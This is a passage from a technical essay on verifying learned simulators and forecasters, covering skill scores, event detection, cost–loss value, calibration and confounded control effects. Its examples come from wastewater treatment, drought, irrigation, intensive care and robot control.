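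| Damped persistence | −1 | 0.64 | 19% | 38% |
| Damped persistence | −0.6 | 0.64 | 46% | 54% |

Damping gives a skill of 0.20 against persistence, but the share of events detected falls from 46% to 19%. Moving the alarm level to −0.6 brings the share back to 46%, because the damped forecast is below −0.6 exactly when the last reading is below −1. An evaluator can tune the alarm level on an earlier period, but this only helps if the forecasts contain some information about the event.

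Squared error also penalizes a forecast twice for getting the timing slightly wrong. Suppose nitrous oxide rises by 1 mg/L for one step. A flat forecast has a total squared error of 1, while a forecast with the right spike one step late has a total of 2, 1 for the missing spike and 1 for the extra one. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes the same problem for rain forecast in the wrong place, and lists methods that accept a nearby match. This is one reason a near-zero forecast of nitrous oxide can score well. In their full model, Simethy and colleagues try to counteract the flattening by tripling the weight of values above the 95th percentile in the training loss.

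Learned weather models show the same flattening. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports that Aurora's five-day forecasts of heat extremes fall short by about 0.28 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of heat. For cold extremes, the shortfall is 0.34 to 0.56 across the models tested. These shortfalls don't prove that the models are faulty, because *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that even an ideal conditional-average forecast underpredicts when the evaluator selects only the cases where an extreme occurred. For a normal variable, the ideal forecast falls short by a fraction 1 − ρ² of the observed departure from the mean, where ρ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. A correlation of 0.85 would therefore produce a shortfall of about 0.28 (author's calculation). Evaluators should also check how often an extreme follows when the simulator predicts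 one.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score events, the evaluator picks a threshold and turns every forecast and every reading into a yes or a no. A hit is an event that the simulator predicted, a miss is one that it didn't predict, and a false alarm is a predicted event that didn't happen. With H hits, M misses and F false alarms, the usual scores are:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{H}{H+M}, \quad \text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{F}{H+F}, \quad \text{CSI} = \frac{H}{H+M+F}, \quad \text{frequency bias} = \frac{H+F}{H+M}.$$

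In the Working Group's example, a year of daily rain forecasts has 82 hits, 23 misses and 38 false alarms. The detection rate is 0.78, the false alarm ratio 0.32, the critical success index (CSI) 0.57 and the frequency bias 1.14, so the forecasters predicted rain slightly too often. A forecaster can raise the detection rate by predicting more events, so it means little without the false alarm ratio. A frequency bias well below 1 is a sign of flattened forecasts.

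Persistence cannot predict the start of an event, because if ammonium is below the limit now, the forecast is that it will stay below. But persistence scores well on long events. For an event that lasts D steps, a persistence forecast h steps ahead misses the first h steps, hits the remaining D − h and raises h false alarms after the event ends. A ten-day event forecast one day ahead therefore gives nine hits, one miss and one false alarm. The detection rate is 90%, even though the operator gets no warning before the event begins.

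To measure warnings, the evaluator should count only forecasts made when no event is under way. For nitrous oxide spikes at Avedøre the procedure might be:

1. Define a spike, for example more than 1 mg/L for at least ten minutes.
2. Keep the forecast origins at which no spike is in progress.
3. Record a warning if the simulator predicts a spike between 45 minutes and three hours ahead, and a hit if one starts within half an hour of the predicted time.
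4. Count each spike once, and each unbroken run of warnings once.

Without the last step, a single false alarm could appear dozens of times in a record with a reading every two minutes.

### Drought forecasts in Bangladesh

Ahnaf and Sarkar compared skill with event detection on the same forecasts, and the two measures often conflicted. They forecast a drought index (SPEI) that measures, in standard deviations, how far rainfall minus potential evaporation over the past 3, 6 or 12 months departs from normal for the time of year. A month at −1 or below counts as drought. They used data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, averaged within each of Bangladesh's eight regions. The models were trained on 1980–2018 and tested on the 576 region-months of 2019–2024.

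They trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method used for the particle forecasts in Elche, and four neural networks to predict each index one month ahead. They then used XGBoost and one selected network per index to predict two and three months ahead. Each configuration was run with five random seeds, for 135 runs in total. The table shows averages over the seeds, and skill is calculated from MSE relative to persistence.

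| Index (drought months in test) | Months ahead | Skill of selected network | Its hits / false alarms | Persistence hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month (119) | 1 | 0.41 | 42 / 23 | 66 / 55 |
| | 2 | 0.39 | 7 / 13 | 38 / 89 |
| | 3 | 0.36 | 0.2 / 1 | 22 / 112 |
| 6-month (156) | 1 | 0.35 | 111 / 25 | 120 / 42 |
| | 2 | 0.37 | 79 / 31 | 91 / 76 |
| | 3 | 0.37 | 56 / 24 | 70 / 101 |
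| 12-month (204) | 1 | 0.15 | 165 / 21 | 174 / 33 |
| | 2 | −0.03 | 130 / 14 | 159 / 51 |
| | 3 | −0.13 | 96 / 14 | 146 / 67 |

For the 3-month index, the network's skill hardly changes with horizon, but its hits fall from 42 to almost none. The most extreme case is XGBoost, which had the highest skill in the study (0.439) three months ahead but detected none of the 119 drought months with any seed. Four of its five versions never forecast a drought, and the fifth forecast one that did not occur.

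XGBoost's high skill comes mostly from being compared with a weak reference. Three months ahead, the 3-month index shares no months with the last observed one, so persistence performs very poorly, with an NSE of −0.989. A constant forecast equal to the test-period average would have had a skill of 0.497, higher than any forecast in the study. XGBoost's NSE was −0.115, so it did worse than that constant.

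Persistence detected 22 of the 119 drought months at this horizon, and the learned simulator detected none. But persistence raised 134 alarms, and the same number placed at random among the 576 region-months would have scored about 28 hits (author's calculation). Neither forecast was therefore useful for drought warning.

The network did best on the 6-month index. Its skill stayed between 0.35 and 0.37 at all three horizons, its CSI was level with that of persistence, and it raised far fewer false alarms. Ahnaf and Sarkar disclose that they chose the networks' input length for this index by looking at test-period scores, which may have helped the network. XGBoost didn't benefit from that choice and reached similar skill two and three months ahead, so the result probably holds.

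At the 12-month scale, the selected network's NSE of 0.872 one month ahead is high, but persistence scored 0.850. The resulting skill of 0.148 has a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.30. Three months ahead, the skill ranged from −0.70 to +0.17 depending on the seed, so a single training run could have shown the network to be either better or worse than persistence.

Ahnaf and Sarkar would put a model into operation only if it beats persistence on both drought detection and squared error. Taken literally, this would rule out even their 6-month forecasts, which only matched persistence on CSI. I think the rule also overrates persistence, because all its hits are continuations of droughts that were already visible. One month ahead, persistence misses only the first month of a drought, so the test contained 53, 36 and 30 onsets for the three indices (author's calculation). The published counts don't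 separate onsets from continuing droughts, so the networks may have caught many of these onsets or none. Ahnaf and Sarkar cite a finding that seasonal climate models detect fewer than 30% of onsets.

### Irrigation warnings in southern Italy

*An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (Scariolo, 2026) also reports the number of missed events alongside skill. The model forecasts hourly soil moisture at a cropland station in Calabria by combining a four-parameter water balance with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that corrects the water balance's errors. An event is an hour when moisture is below the level at which a farmer should irrigate. The test ran from December 2009 to May 2010.

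Twenty-four hours ahead, the model's skill against persistence was 0.094 on RMSE. Scariolo then compared three rules for raising an alarm (false alarms are the author's calculation):

| Alarm when | Hours missed | False alarm hours |
|---|---|---|
| current moisture is below the trigger | 24 | 24 |
| forecast moisture is below the trigger | 9 | 17 |
| the lower end of the forecast's 90% interval is below the trigger | 0 | 51 |

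The first rule is persistence. Here, a small reduction in average error came with a clear improvement in detection, and the interval rule removed the remaining misses but produced more false alarms.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the three rules were probably compared on the onset of only one dry spell. Persistence misses the first 24 hours of each dry spell and raises false alarms for 24 hours after it ends. The test had about 961 dry hours, or 40 days, with exactly 24 misses and 24 false alarms, which is what a single dry spell would produce.

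The advantage also didn't last at longer horizons. At 72 hours the model still had a skill of 0.044, but its forecasts caught 71% of the crossings, compared with 76% for persistence. At one week its skill was 0.012, and it caught 58%, compared with 62%. The interval rule still caught every crossing, but at one week it raised an alarm in every hour when moisture was falling and near the trigger, and 30% of its alarms were false. Scariolo acknowledges that perfect detection is then partly built into the rule, and withdraws the claim at that horizon.

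### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether 51 false alarms are a fair price for 24 fewer misses depends on what each costs. The standard way to settle this is the cost–loss model. Protective action costs C, and an event without protection causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose three hours of extra air cost €50 and a nitrous oxide spike does €250 of damage (invented figures). If extra air prevents all the damage, the operator should act when the probability of a spike is above 20%. Doing nothing costs €75 on average at a probability of 30% and €25 at 10%, compared with €50 for acting. If extra air prevents only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 40%.

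The same model can price a record of past forecasts. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which introduces a system for forecasting extreme rain, uses this formula for the average expense over N cases:

$$\text{expense} = \frac{(H+F)\,C + M\,L}{N}.$$

Applied to the 6-month drought index three months ahead, it gives the following totals, in units of L (author's calculation from the published counts):

| Strategy | C/L = 0.1 | C/L = 0.3 | C/L = 0.8 |
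|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 58 | 173 | 461 |
| Never protect | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Persistence | 103 | 137 | 223 |
| Neural network | 108 | 124 | 164 |

The network is cheapest for anyone whose cost–loss ratio is between about 0.20 and 0.70. Persistence is never the cheapest, despite its higher detection rate. For the 3-month index, acting on XGBoost's three-month-ahead forecasts costs the same as never protecting, whatever the ratio, so the forecast with the highest skill in the study has no value to any user in this cost–loss model.

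A simulator that returns a probability can serve more users than one that returns a single yes or no, because each user can act at a different threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the single forecast for one day ahead had value only for cost–loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Such results usually assume the best probability threshold for each ratio, chosen after seeing the outcomes. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) therefore calls its result the maximum potential value, since a user who must fix a threshold in advance will usually get less.

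The better of two simulators can depend on the user's threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's ensemble with the learned ensemble ArchesWeatherGen on temperature forecasts for Europe in 2021. The two had similar CRPS. The paper then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. In forecasts 15 days ahead, using the learned ensemble instead of ECMWF's lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops. The differences were small for a wind farm deciding how much power to promise, probably because that decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds. The cost functions were invented, and the test covered only one year.

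### Calibrated probabilities

The rule p > C/L only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. To check this, the evaluator groups past forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. The evaluator can check predicted ranges in a similar way. If the errors are roughly normal, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the forecast.

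Singh ran this check on the released version of the robot simulator. It makes five predictions at every step, and its developers use the spread among them to measure uncertainty. At 100 steps, the one-standard-deviation range covered 4.6% of outcomes. To cover 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368. A one-step check would therefore have understated the problem. The released model may have trained on the same recordings, so coverage on new data could be worse.

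An error of that size makes the cost–loss rule useless. Suppose the predicted ammonium peak is 7 mg/L, the limit is 8 mg/L, and the forecast error actually has a standard deviation of 1 mg/L. The probability of a breach is then about 16%, so an operator with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 should act. If the simulator's standard deviation is 31 times too small, the calculated probability is practically zero and the operator does nothing.

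Part of the cause is that the five predictions come from one shared network, with 89% of the parameters in common, so they can't disagree much. The released code also feeds the average of the five back into all of them at every step. When Singh let each prediction continue from its own output, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The simulator also predicts a variance for its own output, and squared error ruins that too. Training compares a random draw from the predicted distribution with the true value $y$, and the expected loss is

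$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean and $\sigma$ the predicted standard deviation. The loss is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the robot is, so training pushes the model towards false certainty.

The spread still tracked the size of the error at 100 steps, with a rank correlation of +0.90. Singh fitted one multiplier for the spread at each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought one-standard-deviation coverage within ten percentage points of the target at all six horizons tested. Two-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Those large errors matter most for rare events, so counting how often past events followed each stated probability is safer than relying on a rescaled standard deviation.

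Scariolo's 90% intervals came much closer to 90% coverage, with the two types covering 82.6% and 87.5% of outcomes a day ahead. But the first type, which has the same width in all conditions, covered only 74% in wet periods, when forecasts are hardest. Average coverage can hide poor performance in some conditions, just as average error can.

### Comparing predicted with observed spread

Event counts need a threshold and enough events, which an evaluator may not have at first. A simpler check is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the forecasts in a cell divided by that of the readings. If forecasts and readings are both normal with the same mean, a ratio of 0.8 means that forecasts fall more than one standard deviation of the readings below the mean a third less often than the readings do, and more than two below it nearly three quarters less often (author's calculation).

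Ahnaf and Sarkar's selected networks had ratios of 0.78, 0.94 and 0.94 for the 3-, 6- and 12-month indices one month ahead. For the 3-month index, the ratio nearly equals the correlation between forecasts and observations, 0.77 (author's calculation from the published R²), as it should for a best-average forecast, so the missed droughts for that index aren't evidence of a badly trained network. For the 6-month index, the ratio is higher than the correlation of 0.85, which is consistent with its better detection.

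When a simulator starts from the last reading, the ratio for the level can look good because most of the level is carried over. The ratio for predicted changes is a stricter check, which matters because an onset requires a change. For the 6-month index, the ratio was only 0.56 for changes, against 0.94 for the level.

A ratio near 1 does not prove that the simulator is good, since persistence has a ratio of 1 and random noise with the right variance would too. A strong seasonal cycle can also raise the ratio, so the evaluator should subtract the seasonal average first. If the simulator returns an ensemble, the average of the sampled futures will look flat even when each one has realistic peaks. The evaluator should then compute the ratio for individual futures, and the operator should estimate the probability of an event as the share of futures in which it happens.

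## When the operator asks about a different plan

In all the tests so far, the simulator received the controls that the plant actually used, and the evaluator compared its forecast with what followed. These tests show whether the simulator can forecast. But an operator choosing between two aeration plans needs to know how much the choice changes ammonium, and a simulator that forecasts well can get the size of that change wrong, or even its direction.

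### How an accurate simulator can learn a wrong effect

Suppose the ammonium in a tank changes each hour by L − 0.5u, where L is the incoming load and u is the amount of air. The control system supplies one unit of air per unit of load, so u = L in every recorded hour, and the recorded change in ammonium is L − 0.5L = 0.5u. A simulator without a measurement of the load will learn that ammonium rises by 0.5 for each unit of air. Its forecasts are perfect for every recorded hour. But if the operator asks what one more unit of air would do, the simulator predicts a rise of 0.5 when ammonium would fall by 0.5.

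Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, here the load, drives both the control and the outcome. Measuring the load helps only if the controls sometimes depart from their usual response to it. Suppose these departures have a standard deviation of 0.1 and random influences on ammonium have a standard deviation of 0.5. Compared with a simulator that has learned the right effect, one that has learned the reversed effect then has an RMSE only 2% higher, and one that has learned no effect has an RMSE only 0.5% higher (author's calculation). Few test periods are long enough to detect such small differences.

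Avedøre's control system also reacts to the measured concentrations, so the plant's records probably have the same problem.

### Skill at predicting the difference

Let Δ be the true difference in a state variable between two plans, and Δ̂ the difference that the simulator predicts. The matching naive forecast is that the change of plan has no effect, so Δ̂ = 0. Persistence and climatology make this forecast automatically. Skill against it is

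$$SS_\Delta = 1 - \frac{E[(\hat\Delta - \Delta)^2]}{E[\Delta^2]}.$$

If the simulator always predicts β times the true effect, this equals 1 − (1 − β)². For a true effect of −0.5 mg/L:

| Predicted effect, mg/L | Plan-difference skill |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −3 |
| +0.5 | −3 |

A simulator does worse than the assumption that nothing changes if it predicts a change in the wrong direction, or a change in the right direction that is more than twice the actual size.

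A simulator's accuracy under the recorded plan puts few limits on its plan-difference skill. The error in a predicted difference is the simulator's error under one plan minus its error under the other. If both errors have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the error in the difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 0.8 mg/L, about the published ammonium error at 1,000 steps, and the true difference is 0.5 mg/L, the plan-difference skill on RMSE is +0.49 when ρ = 0.95 and −0.60 when ρ = 0.5 (author's calculation). A test on the recorded plan measures σ for that plan but gives no information about ρ.

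The evaluator can't measure Δ directly either, because the plant can only run one plan at a time. Most published evidence therefore addresses weaker questions, such as whether the simulator uses its control inputs at all and whether it responds to them in the right direction.

### Drug doses and severity of illness

Intensive care records are a clear case of confounding because doctors choose doses based on the patient's condition. A patient receives a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because the pressure is falling, so a model trained on the records may learn that vasopressors go with falling pressure.

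Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, trained 81 neural networks on hourly records of 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. At test time, they set all the doses of fluids and vasopressors given to the networks as inputs to zero, or shuffled them at random. The error stayed almost the same, varying by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the three severity scores and 0.1 for the third.

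The result is a little less striking than it sounds. A third of the 81 networks were trained only on average doses (author's calculation from the design), so they could not have learned a drug effect. For the networks trained on real doses, replacing every dose with the average raised the error, so they made some use of the doses. Park and colleagues suspect that doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the records to reveal an effect. They also say the networks may have failed to use the doses well.

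Treatment data can improve a forecast. In *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark built from intensive-care records, adding treatments raised one model's AUROC by 0.112 on a task that follows patients over time. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients who will have an event above those who won't, with 0.5 for chance. Treatments also reflect the doctor's judgment of the patient's condition, so this gain doesn't show that the model learned what the drugs do.

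In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier result to confounding and try to correct for it. Their simulator, PhysioWorld, predicts nine vital signs. At each step it runs twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero, and takes the difference as the drugs' effect. It compares that effect with 70 rules from pharmacology, which state whether each of 28 drugs raises or lowers a given vital sign. If the effect has the wrong direction, the simulator sets it to zero. If the rules give two active drugs opposite directions, it leaves the effect unchanged. The correction changed 54 to 61% of the effects that had a rule.

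On patients like those in the training data, PhysioWorld's RMSE was 7.95 with or without the rules. The rules helped when Xu and colleagues trained on lightly treated patients and tested on heavily treated ones, or the reverse. The table gives skill against persistence on RMSE (author's calculation from the published errors). PatchTST is a general-purpose forecaster that also received the planned treatments.

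| Test patients | PatchTST | PhysioWorld without rules | PhysioWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar to training patients | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| different age group | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| different intensity of vasopressor treatment | −0.12 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| different intensity of sedation | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Across five such shifts, PhysioWorld's error was 8 to 12% lower than the best outside competitor's. It was only 0.6 to 2.4% lower than the error of a simpler version that corrects just the final prediction (author's calculation).

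Xu and colleagues also set the doses to zero and counted how often each model's prediction moved in the direction that pharmacology implies. Three general forecasters were right 36 to 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, even though their predictions moved about as much as PhysioWorld's. PhysioWorld was right 86% of the time, partly because it has pharmacological rules built in. When they inverted all 70 rules, its skill under changed conditions fell from 0.198 to −0.058, below the 0.053 of the version without rules. Directions estimated from the hospital records alone agreed with pharmacology on only 48% of the 70 pairs, no better than guessing.

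PhysioWorld also kept most of its skill over persistence in rollouts, scoring 0.258 after one step and 0.247 after eight, while PatchTST's skill fell from 0.23 to 0.15 (the PatchTST figures are the author's calculation). But these rollouts, like the tests on other groups of patients, used the doses that doctors actually gave. Both are therefore recorded-plan tests, though harder than usual, and don't show how accurately PhysioWorld predicts the difference between two treatments. Its rules constrain only the direction of an effect, not its size.

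### Forecast accuracy and direction of response

*On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the direction check to a wider range of systems. It compares many learned simulator designs on eight public datasets, covering a greenhouse, heat pumps in buildings, district heating, wastewater, anesthesia, intensive care and two groups of people wearing glucose monitors. For five of these datasets, it lists 21 mechanisms, which are pairs of a control and a state variable where the direction of the control's effect is known.

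Their measure, mechanism consistency, works as follows:

1. Take a test window and make a forecast under the recorded plan.
2. Shift one control by ten percentiles of its usual range, and leave everything else alone.
3. Make a second forecast and average the change over the 16 predicted steps.
4. Count the share of windows in which the change has the known direction, ignoring windows in which the forecast hardly moves.

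A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the five datasets, every design scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The design with the lowest forecast error scored at or below chance on four of the five. District heating was the exception, with scores from 0.88 to 0.99.

The scores for single mechanisms vary enormously. The table shows them for the design that did best on average among the ways of feeding in the plan:

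| Control raised | Expected effect | Share of forecasts in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| dopamine | heart rate rises | 0.99 |
| district-heating valve opening | flow rises | 0.97 |
| greenhouse heating-pipe temperature | air temperature rises | 0.97 |
| propofol | depth-of-anesthesia index falls | 0.24 |
| norepinephrine | mean blood pressure rises | 0.14 |
| greenhouse carbon dioxide dosing | carbon dioxide level rises | 0.08 |

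A valve acts directly on the flow through it, and its effect is clear in the records. Doctors give norepinephrine when blood pressure is low, and a grower probably adds carbon dioxide when the level is low, so both are associated in the records with low values even though they raise them. The same simulator design had 17% lower forecast error than one that ignored the plan and the outside drivers, so these inputs were useful for forecasting even where the simulator had their effects backwards.

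Zhang and colleagues then added a training penalty for responses in the wrong direction. Consistency on the 12 penalized mechanisms rose above 0.99, while the median forecast error changed by only −0.05%. Two simulators can thus have nearly the same forecast error and predict opposite effects. The improvement did not generalize, though. Among the mechanisms left out of training, the score for vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure, fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

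Some scores depend as much on the check as on the simulators. Zhang and colleagues expect raising a heat pump's setpoint in cooling mode to lower the indoor temperature, but a higher cooling setpoint normally means less cooling and a warmer room. Unless the dataset encodes the setpoint unusually, the design that scored 0.21 on this mechanism got the direction right about 79% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also excluded their only wastewater mechanism after seeing its scores, which they disclose. Metal salts remove phosphate, but the simulators predicted a decrease in only 3 to 21% of windows. The paper's explanation is that the chemistry takes longer than the 32-minute forecast. A delay would explain a missing effect, but a reversed one looks more like confounding, since plants add more salt when phosphate is high.

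Xu and all four co-authors of the intensive-care study also worked on this one, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

### The wastewater what-if runs

Simethy and colleagues tested how CCSS-RS responds to changed plans in two windows, one with a large swing in ammonium and one with strong oxygen cycles. They kept the recorded history, changed one control, and compared the new rollout with the rollout under the recorded plan. The table gives the shifts, presumably in mg/L:

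| Window | Change to the plan | Ammonium, step 300 | Ammonium, step 1,000 | Nitrous oxide, step 300 | Nitrous oxide, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium swing | oxygen setpoint +0.2 | +1.38 | +0.88 | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| | oxygen setpoint −0.2 | −1.07 | −1.87 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| | valve +10 points | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Oxygen cycles | oxygen setpoint +0.2 | +0.53 | +1.41 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
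| | oxygen setpoint −0.2 | −1.73 | −2.33 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| | valve +10 points | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Predicted ammonium rises and falls with the oxygen setpoint in all eight comparisons. It should move the opposite way, because the bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate. In *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025), an automatic controller that cut the air to all reactors left ammonium close to its level in the incoming sewage. The predicted shifts are also large, and the biggest exceeds 2.2 mg/L, the standard deviation of ammonium over the two-year record.

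An operator who believed these runs would lower the oxygen setpoint to protect the outflow, and would also save electricity. If less oxygen actually leaves more ammonium, as it usually does, that would bring the plant closer to breaching its permit. The eight-plan ranking uses a third window, where the simulator also predicts less ammonium at a lower setpoint.

The other effects change direction. In the ammonium window, raising the setpoint increases nitrous oxide at step 300 but reduces it at step 1,000, when lowering the setpoint also reduces it. The valve's effect on ammonium changes sign in the oxygen window, but it is so close to zero that the change means little.

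Several things could produce a reversed setpoint effect:

- The control system may raise the oxygen setpoint when ammonium is high, in which case the records pair high setpoints with high ammonium.
- Simethy and colleagues held all the outside drivers at their recorded values, and these include the airflow from the blowers. The simulator therefore received a higher oxygen target with no extra air. In the records, that combination might mainly occur when the load is heavy.
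- The altered setpoints may be rare or impossible in practice. According to *Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment*, the lower quartile of the setpoint is 0 and the median and upper quartile are both 1.0. Subtracting 0.2 from a setpoint of zero gives a negative oxygen target unless the code clips it.

The tiny valve effect may be roughly right. If the control system holds oxygen at its setpoint, opening a valve further shouldn't matter much. The blowers also feed a shared pipe, so with total airflow fixed, a wider valve can only take air from other tanks.

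Simethy and colleagues claim that the simulator is sensitive enough to tell candidate plans apart, but they call its responses "learned associations, not causal guarantees". They attribute the irregular responses to differences between operating regimes, such as aerated and unaerated phases. That might explain the nitrous oxide responses, but it explains ammonium less well, since ammonium responded the same way in every setpoint comparison. They also chose the two windows from those with the best forecasts under the recorded plan, so the runs show the simulator under favorable conditions.

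A simulator's sensitivity to planned controls is weak evidence that it can rank plans. Simethy and colleagues found that removing the mechanism that feeds planned controls and outside drivers directly into the rollout raised RMSE by 11% at 1,000 steps. These future inputs clearly help the simulator forecast, but a simulator that reversed a control's effect would pass the same test. In their discussion, they say that the ability to rank plans differs from benchmark accuracy and needs its own explicit test, which they haven't run yet.

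### Controllers trained inside a simulator

These errors matter more when a computer searches for the best plan inside a simulator. Singh trained walking controllers for the four-legged robot inside various versions of its learned simulator, then tested each controller in the conventional physics model. Eighteen versions were copies of the released simulator, trained a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the released simulator at one and eight steps ahead, but only two did so at 100 steps and only two at 368.

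Thirteen of the 18 copies produced controllers that failed, mostly by falling over. As few as 20 extra training steps could spoil the simulator for this purpose. If Singh had picked the three simulators with the lowest error one or eight steps ahead, all three would have produced controllers that failed.

Singh also built simulators from scratch, using six million steps of physics data. One was more accurate than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh tested it with a controller already known to walk, the controller fell in 39% of the simulated episodes. The same controller never fell in the released simulator.

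One likely cause is that training a controller searches for behavior that earns high reward in the simulator, and it can find behavior that does so because the simulator is wrong. In an earlier batch, failed controllers had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the known walking controller did. For a controller trained in the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9. The recordings also contained no falls, so a simulator trained on them had no examples of falling. Singh says the cause remains unknown.

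Choosing the best of a few plans is a milder version of the same search. If eight plans are equally good and the simulator's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L, the chosen plan will look about 0.7 mg/L better than it is, on average (author's calculation).

The main statistical tests, which Singh had fixed in advance, were inconclusive. Among 19 simulators, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking quality was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.65. An earlier test on nine simulators gave +0.23, with an even wider interval. It was also unclear whether two checks that need no recorded future ranked the simulators better than short-horizon error did. The results show that better accuracy at short horizons can come with much worse controllers, but they don't show that accuracy is irrelevant to walking.

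Running the known walking controller inside each simulator ranked the 19 simulators most accurately, with rank correlations of about +0.8. This was a secondary test, and all the simulators descended from the one released model, so it may only have measured how far each copy had drifted from the original. The test also needs a controller that people already trust. A treatment plant has one, since its existing control system has years of records. An evaluator could connect a copy of that system to the simulator and check whether simulated ammonium, oxygen and phase lengths match the plant's records.

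### The average effect as a harder baseline

Biologists have an advantage over plant operators here, because they can change one group of cells and keep another as a control. Researchers train models to predict how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of all the other genes. The experimenter chooses the gene, so the cell's condition confounds the results much less.

The models still do not consistently beat simple baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders concluded in *Nature Methods* in 2025 that deep learning did not yet outperform simple linear baselines at this task, a result that *Right Look, Wrong Destination* (2026) cites. *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, describes the evidence as mixed. Linear models and plain averages can match or beat complex models in some settings, but gene-specific measures can reveal advantages of deep learning. Its introduction also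 warns that a simple model can agree well with the data overall and still be badly wrong about which genes respond. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a 2025 paper arguing that deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines when the metrics are well calibrated.

Two baselines in this field are useful for comparing plans. *MRFlow* (2026) includes the average of the untreated cells, which is equivalent to predicting no effect. *VCLMU* (2026) uses the average of all treated cells in the training data, whichever gene the experimenters changed. This second baseline can do well because many gene changes have similar effects, such as a general stress response.

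Suppose three plans at a plant would change ammonium by −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2 mg/L. A forecast of −0.6 for every plan has a skill of 0.77 against the no-effect forecast (author's calculation), but it can't help the operator choose among the three. An evaluator who has measured the effects of several plans should also compare the simulator with their average effect, estimated from earlier trials, because only skill against that average shows that the simulator can tell the plans apart.

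### Ways to test a predicted effect

**Planned step tests.** The most convincing test is to change the plan on purpose, at times chosen by lot. After each change, the evaluator rolls the simulator out twice, once with the new plan and once as if the old plan had continued, and compares both forecasts with the readings. Let e be the error that the old-plan forecast would have had if the plant had kept to the old plan. Then

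$$\text{MSE}_{\text{old}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{new}} = E[\Delta^2] - E[(\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2] - 2E[\hat\Delta\, e].$$

The first two terms are the simulator's improvement over the no-effect forecast. The last term averages to zero if the timing is random and the test includes equal steps up and down. In ordinary records it doesn't, because operators change the controls when something is happening to the state. This is why swapping the doses in old hospital records can't measure whether a model has learned a drug's effect.

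If daily average ammonium varies by 1 mg/L for other reasons, detecting a 0.5 mg/L difference between two plans takes about 64 days under each (author's calculation, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level). Avedøre has four parallel treatment lines, so staff could change the setpoint in one and leave another alone. If the daily difference between those two lines varies by only 0.5 mg/L, about ten days would be enough. This estimate assumes independent days, and the shared blowers could carry some of the effect into the comparison line. Staff would also have to keep the setpoint changes small and avoid days when ammonium is near the limit, so the test wouldn't cover the conditions in which a wrong prediction does the most harm.

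The controls sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the state of the tank, such as a blower breakdown or scheduled maintenance. The evaluator can apply the same comparison to these natural experiments, after checking that ammonium was behaving normally just beforehand. The evaluator can also compare hours on either side of a fixed threshold. Avedøre switches to a storm-water mode when inflow exceeds a preset level, so hours just below and just above that level have nearly the same weather but different controls. This comparison measures the effect of the whole storm mode at high inflow, which may not be what the operator wants to know. There may also be too few suitable events for a reliable average.

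Sign checks need no new data and take minutes. The evaluator and the plant's engineers write down which direction each effect should go and how long it should take. The evaluator then shifts one control at a time over several hundred windows, moving related inputs with it, so a higher oxygen setpoint should come with more airflow. A simulator that gets a well-established direction wrong is unfit to compare plans that differ in that control, however good its forecasts are. Getting the direction right is only a minimum requirement, because the size of the effect could still be badly wrong. If the developers trained the simulator to respect a given sign, passing the check on that sign adds no evidence.

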